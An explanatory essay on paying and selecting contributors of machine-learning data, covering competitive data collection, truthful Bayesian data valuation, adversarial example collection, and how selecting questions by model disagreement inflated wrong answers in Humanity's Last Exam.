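A competition can reward improvement without a sponsor's test set for each task. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Dungeon*, workers on Mechanical Turk taught a virtual dragon to follow written commands in a text adventure game. An example consisted of a command, such as "drink some beer, and then walk through the forest to the tower", and the correct series of actions. Their method, Mechanical Turker Descent, worked in rounds:

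1. Each of 30 workers wrote at least 10 examples. After each one, they found out whether the current model already got it right.
2. The system trained a separate model for each worker, using that worker's examples and all the data from earlier rounds.
3. It tested each model on the other workers' new examples and on a shared test set.
4. The workers with the best models won a bonus, and everyone's examples went into the shared data for the next round.

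An easy example didn't improve the worker's own model, and it gave the rival models an easy test question. Workers therefore had a reason to avoid examples the model already got right, whereas contributors under the refund rule could use the same information to find such examples.

Yang and colleagues ran five rounds and compared the results with ordinary data collection, in which workers earned a fixed amount per example. The total pay was the same. The table shows how often the trained models carried out a command correctly:

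| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed pay, 10 examples each | 33.4% |
| Competition, 10 examples each, no information about the model | 38.6% |
| Competition, 10 examples each | 40.2% |
| Competition, at least 10 examples each | 41.8% |

Most of the gain came from the competition itself. Telling workers what the model already knew added 1.6 points, and letting them write more examples added another 1.6. The full competition helped most on difficult commands. On four-action commands, accuracy was 22.6% with the full competition and 9.4% with fixed pay. Fixed pay did slightly better on commands that required only one action.

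The comparison seems fair, because the competition with 10 examples each also beat fixed pay on test examples from the fixed-pay group, by 47.8% to 46.1%. But the method needs a separate model for every worker in every round, which would be expensive with large models. It also assumes that most workers label correctly. If they all made the same mistake, a model that learned it would score well on their examples. Workers in this study would have found it hard to cheat together because they couldn't communicate and the system grouped them at random, but a public blockchain provides no such protection.

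### Rewarding honest data

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) study how to stop contributors from changing their data to earn more. The contributors are a few organisations, such as hospitals, that pool data to train a shared model. If they know the test set, they can leave out any data that don't help with it. If payment depends on a measure that needs no test set, such as the amount of information in the data, they may be able to raise that measure by submitting copies of their data.

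Their solution is to keep the test set, T, secret and give a dataset D the value

v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T).

This measures how much more probable the test data become after the model learns from D. It applies to Bayesian models, which start with stated beliefs and update them using the rules of probability.

The formula penalises someone who submits only what the model already agrees with. Suppose a contributor has ten reviews containing "wicked", seven positive and three negative. The model has no other data and initially treats every possible share of positive reviews as equally likely. From the ten reviews, the contributor estimates a 67% chance that a hidden test review will be positive.

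| What the contributor submits | Model's estimate of positive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reviews | 67% | 0.057 |
| Three copies of all ten | 69% | 0.056 |
| Only the three negative reviews | 20% | −0.454 |

Copying the reviews makes the model slightly overconfident, so copying earns a little less. Submitting only the negative reviews is much worse than submitting nothing, which has a value of zero.

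Sim and colleagues prove that honesty maximises a contributor's expected reward if the others are honest too. The reward also depends on what the others submit, so redundant data earn less. In their main experiments, one of three data sources shared only half of its data, added noise, submitted three copies, or added mislabelled artificial data. Honest submission earned more than any of these strategies. This no longer held when they added a lot of noise to the test labels, because data that made the model less certain could then score better.

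None of those strategies involved withholding data that a current model gets wrong, so the experiments don't test the agreement filter directly. The proof also assumes that everyone accepts the same statistical model and that each source submits only one dataset. The second assumption would be hard to enforce on a public blockchain.

A group without a secret test set can use part of each source's data to test the others. Sim and colleagues found that a source must not earn anything for doing well on its own test data, because it could choose its training data to match. This version keeps the incentive to be honest but is slightly less fair, because each source faces a different combination of tests.

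### Collecting what the model gets wrong

A more direct remedy is to ask people for examples that the model gets wrong. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did this in *Beat the Machine* (2015), a game that paid players more for an error the more confident the model was in it. Players found more errors than the usual methods did, and many more high-confidence errors. The errors also tended to form coherent groups that the model had missed entirely, as sarcasm does for the film program.

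In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) used the approach to build a large dataset. The task was to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. A writer received a passage and one of the three labels, then tried to write a statement that fitted the label but fooled the model. When the model got it wrong, other people checked the writer's label. The process ran for three rounds, with stronger models in the later ones. Training on the new examples together with older data improved results on several existing tests, so the models learned more than how to handle odd tricks.

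*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a public website for several language tasks. Its contributors look for examples that a model gets wrong but another person would get right. Without the second requirement, the easiest way to beat the model would be to submit a wrong label.

### The opposite bias

Disagreements are a useful addition to ordinary data, but a dataset of disagreements alone is as unrepresentative as one that contains none. The film program misclassifies 45 of the 900 plain reviews and 80 of the 100 sarcastic ones, so sarcastic reviews would make up 64% of the disagreements, compared with 10% of all reviews. With two classes, a new model could fit the disagreements perfectly by reversing every answer the old one gives, but it would then be right on only 12.5% of all reviews.

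Searching for disagreement can also fit the data too closely to one model's weaknesses. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other datasets of that kind, but worse on a varied set of ordinary questions from other sources.

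The most serious problem is that disagreement selects wrong labels as well as wrong predictions. If a two-class model is right with probability a, and a share e of the labels are wrong independently of the model's errors, the share of false labels among the disagreements is

a × e / [a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)].

As a model gets better, its disagreements with the labels are more likely to be the contributor's mistake. If 10% of labels are wrong, false labels make up 21% of the disagreements when the model is right 70% of the time, 50% when it is right 90% of the time and 92% when it is right 99% of the time.

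### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions for testing language models, shows how large this effect can be. Its makers selected questions by disagreement, though for a test rather than for training data. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that they wanted a harder test because models already scored more than 90% on popular ones.

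Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited experts to submit questions with answers for *Humanity's Last Exam* and offered $500,000 in prizes. The system first put each question to several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this check and went to human reviewers.

A question with a wrong official answer is very likely to pass such a test, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed the test. They would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. The reviewers would have to find most of them to bring the share down to 5%.

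Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which develops AI systems for scientific research, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and judged about 29% of them to be wrong or misleading. It blamed the incentives used to collect the questions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, found an error rate of 18% in its own check. Both figures are for limited sets of questions, so they may not apply to the whole exam.

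Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed audit, *HLE-Verified*, which covered all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the explanation, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. In the uncertain group, the experts often lacked the specialist knowledge or evidence to decide.

Zhai and colleagues then tested several leading models on the questions whose wording or official answer had changed. Accuracy on these rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. On the full set of text questions, models gained about 8 to 12 points, so many of their apparent mistakes were due to errors in the exam.

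The audit may itself be biased. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times, and used strong disagreement with the official answer as one sign of a problem. Human experts made the final decisions, but this approach is better at finding errors the models disagree with than errors they share, because disagreement won't flag a question if the models and the official answer are wrong in the same way. Missing those errors would make the revised exam somewhat too favourable to the models, although the audit doesn't show by how much.

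Used with care, disagreement is still a low-effort way to choose which labels to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. People then checked the original exam materials to decide whether the labels were right. They found two wrong labels among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and none in the other two exams with such questions. The remaining flagged questions were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions.

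The makers of Humanity's Last Exam also revised it in April 2025, removing errors that people had correctly reported through a reward programme and questions that were easy to answer by searching the web. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that models' scores remained similar. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a later version, HLE-Rolling, which the makers keep updating with corrections from outside experts. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. These replacements keep the exam useful for stronger models but still favour questions that models get wrong, so the new questions need especially careful checking.

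### Comparing the remedies

The remedies have different costs and fail in different ways:

| Remedy | Main cost | How people could game it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random acceptance | Labels for a random sample, and more variance | Submit many false labels and hope that some get in | Every kind of example has some chance of selection |
| Payment for improvement | A bounty, a secret test set and repeated retraining | Find out what is in the test set, or split data between accounts | The test set represents real use |
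| Search for disagreement | People to write examples and others to check them | Submit wrong or ambiguous labels | The checkers can recognise the right answer |

Random acceptance is the hardest to game if the developer chooses the sample and pays independent people to label it. Nobody has to know in advance where the model fails. It's probably also the cheapest for a small project, since even 200 labelled reviews would reveal the film program's problem with sarcasm.

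An outside check of a random sample is likely to miss rare mistakes. If a model makes a certain mistake on one review in 10,000, a random sample of 200 reviews has only a 2% chance of including it. Payment for improvement has the same weakness, because correcting the mistake would usually earn nothing if improvement is measured on a test set of 200. Someone who suspects the mistake could write ten examples of it in an afternoon, although those examples wouldn't show how common it is.

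For most projects, searching for disagreement is a good way to find corrections, provided that someone other than the contributor checks the labels. Testing the model on a separate random sample can then show whether the corrections improved it on ordinary cases. Paying for improvement is worth adding if contributors need a financial reason to take part and a sponsor can keep a representative test set secret.
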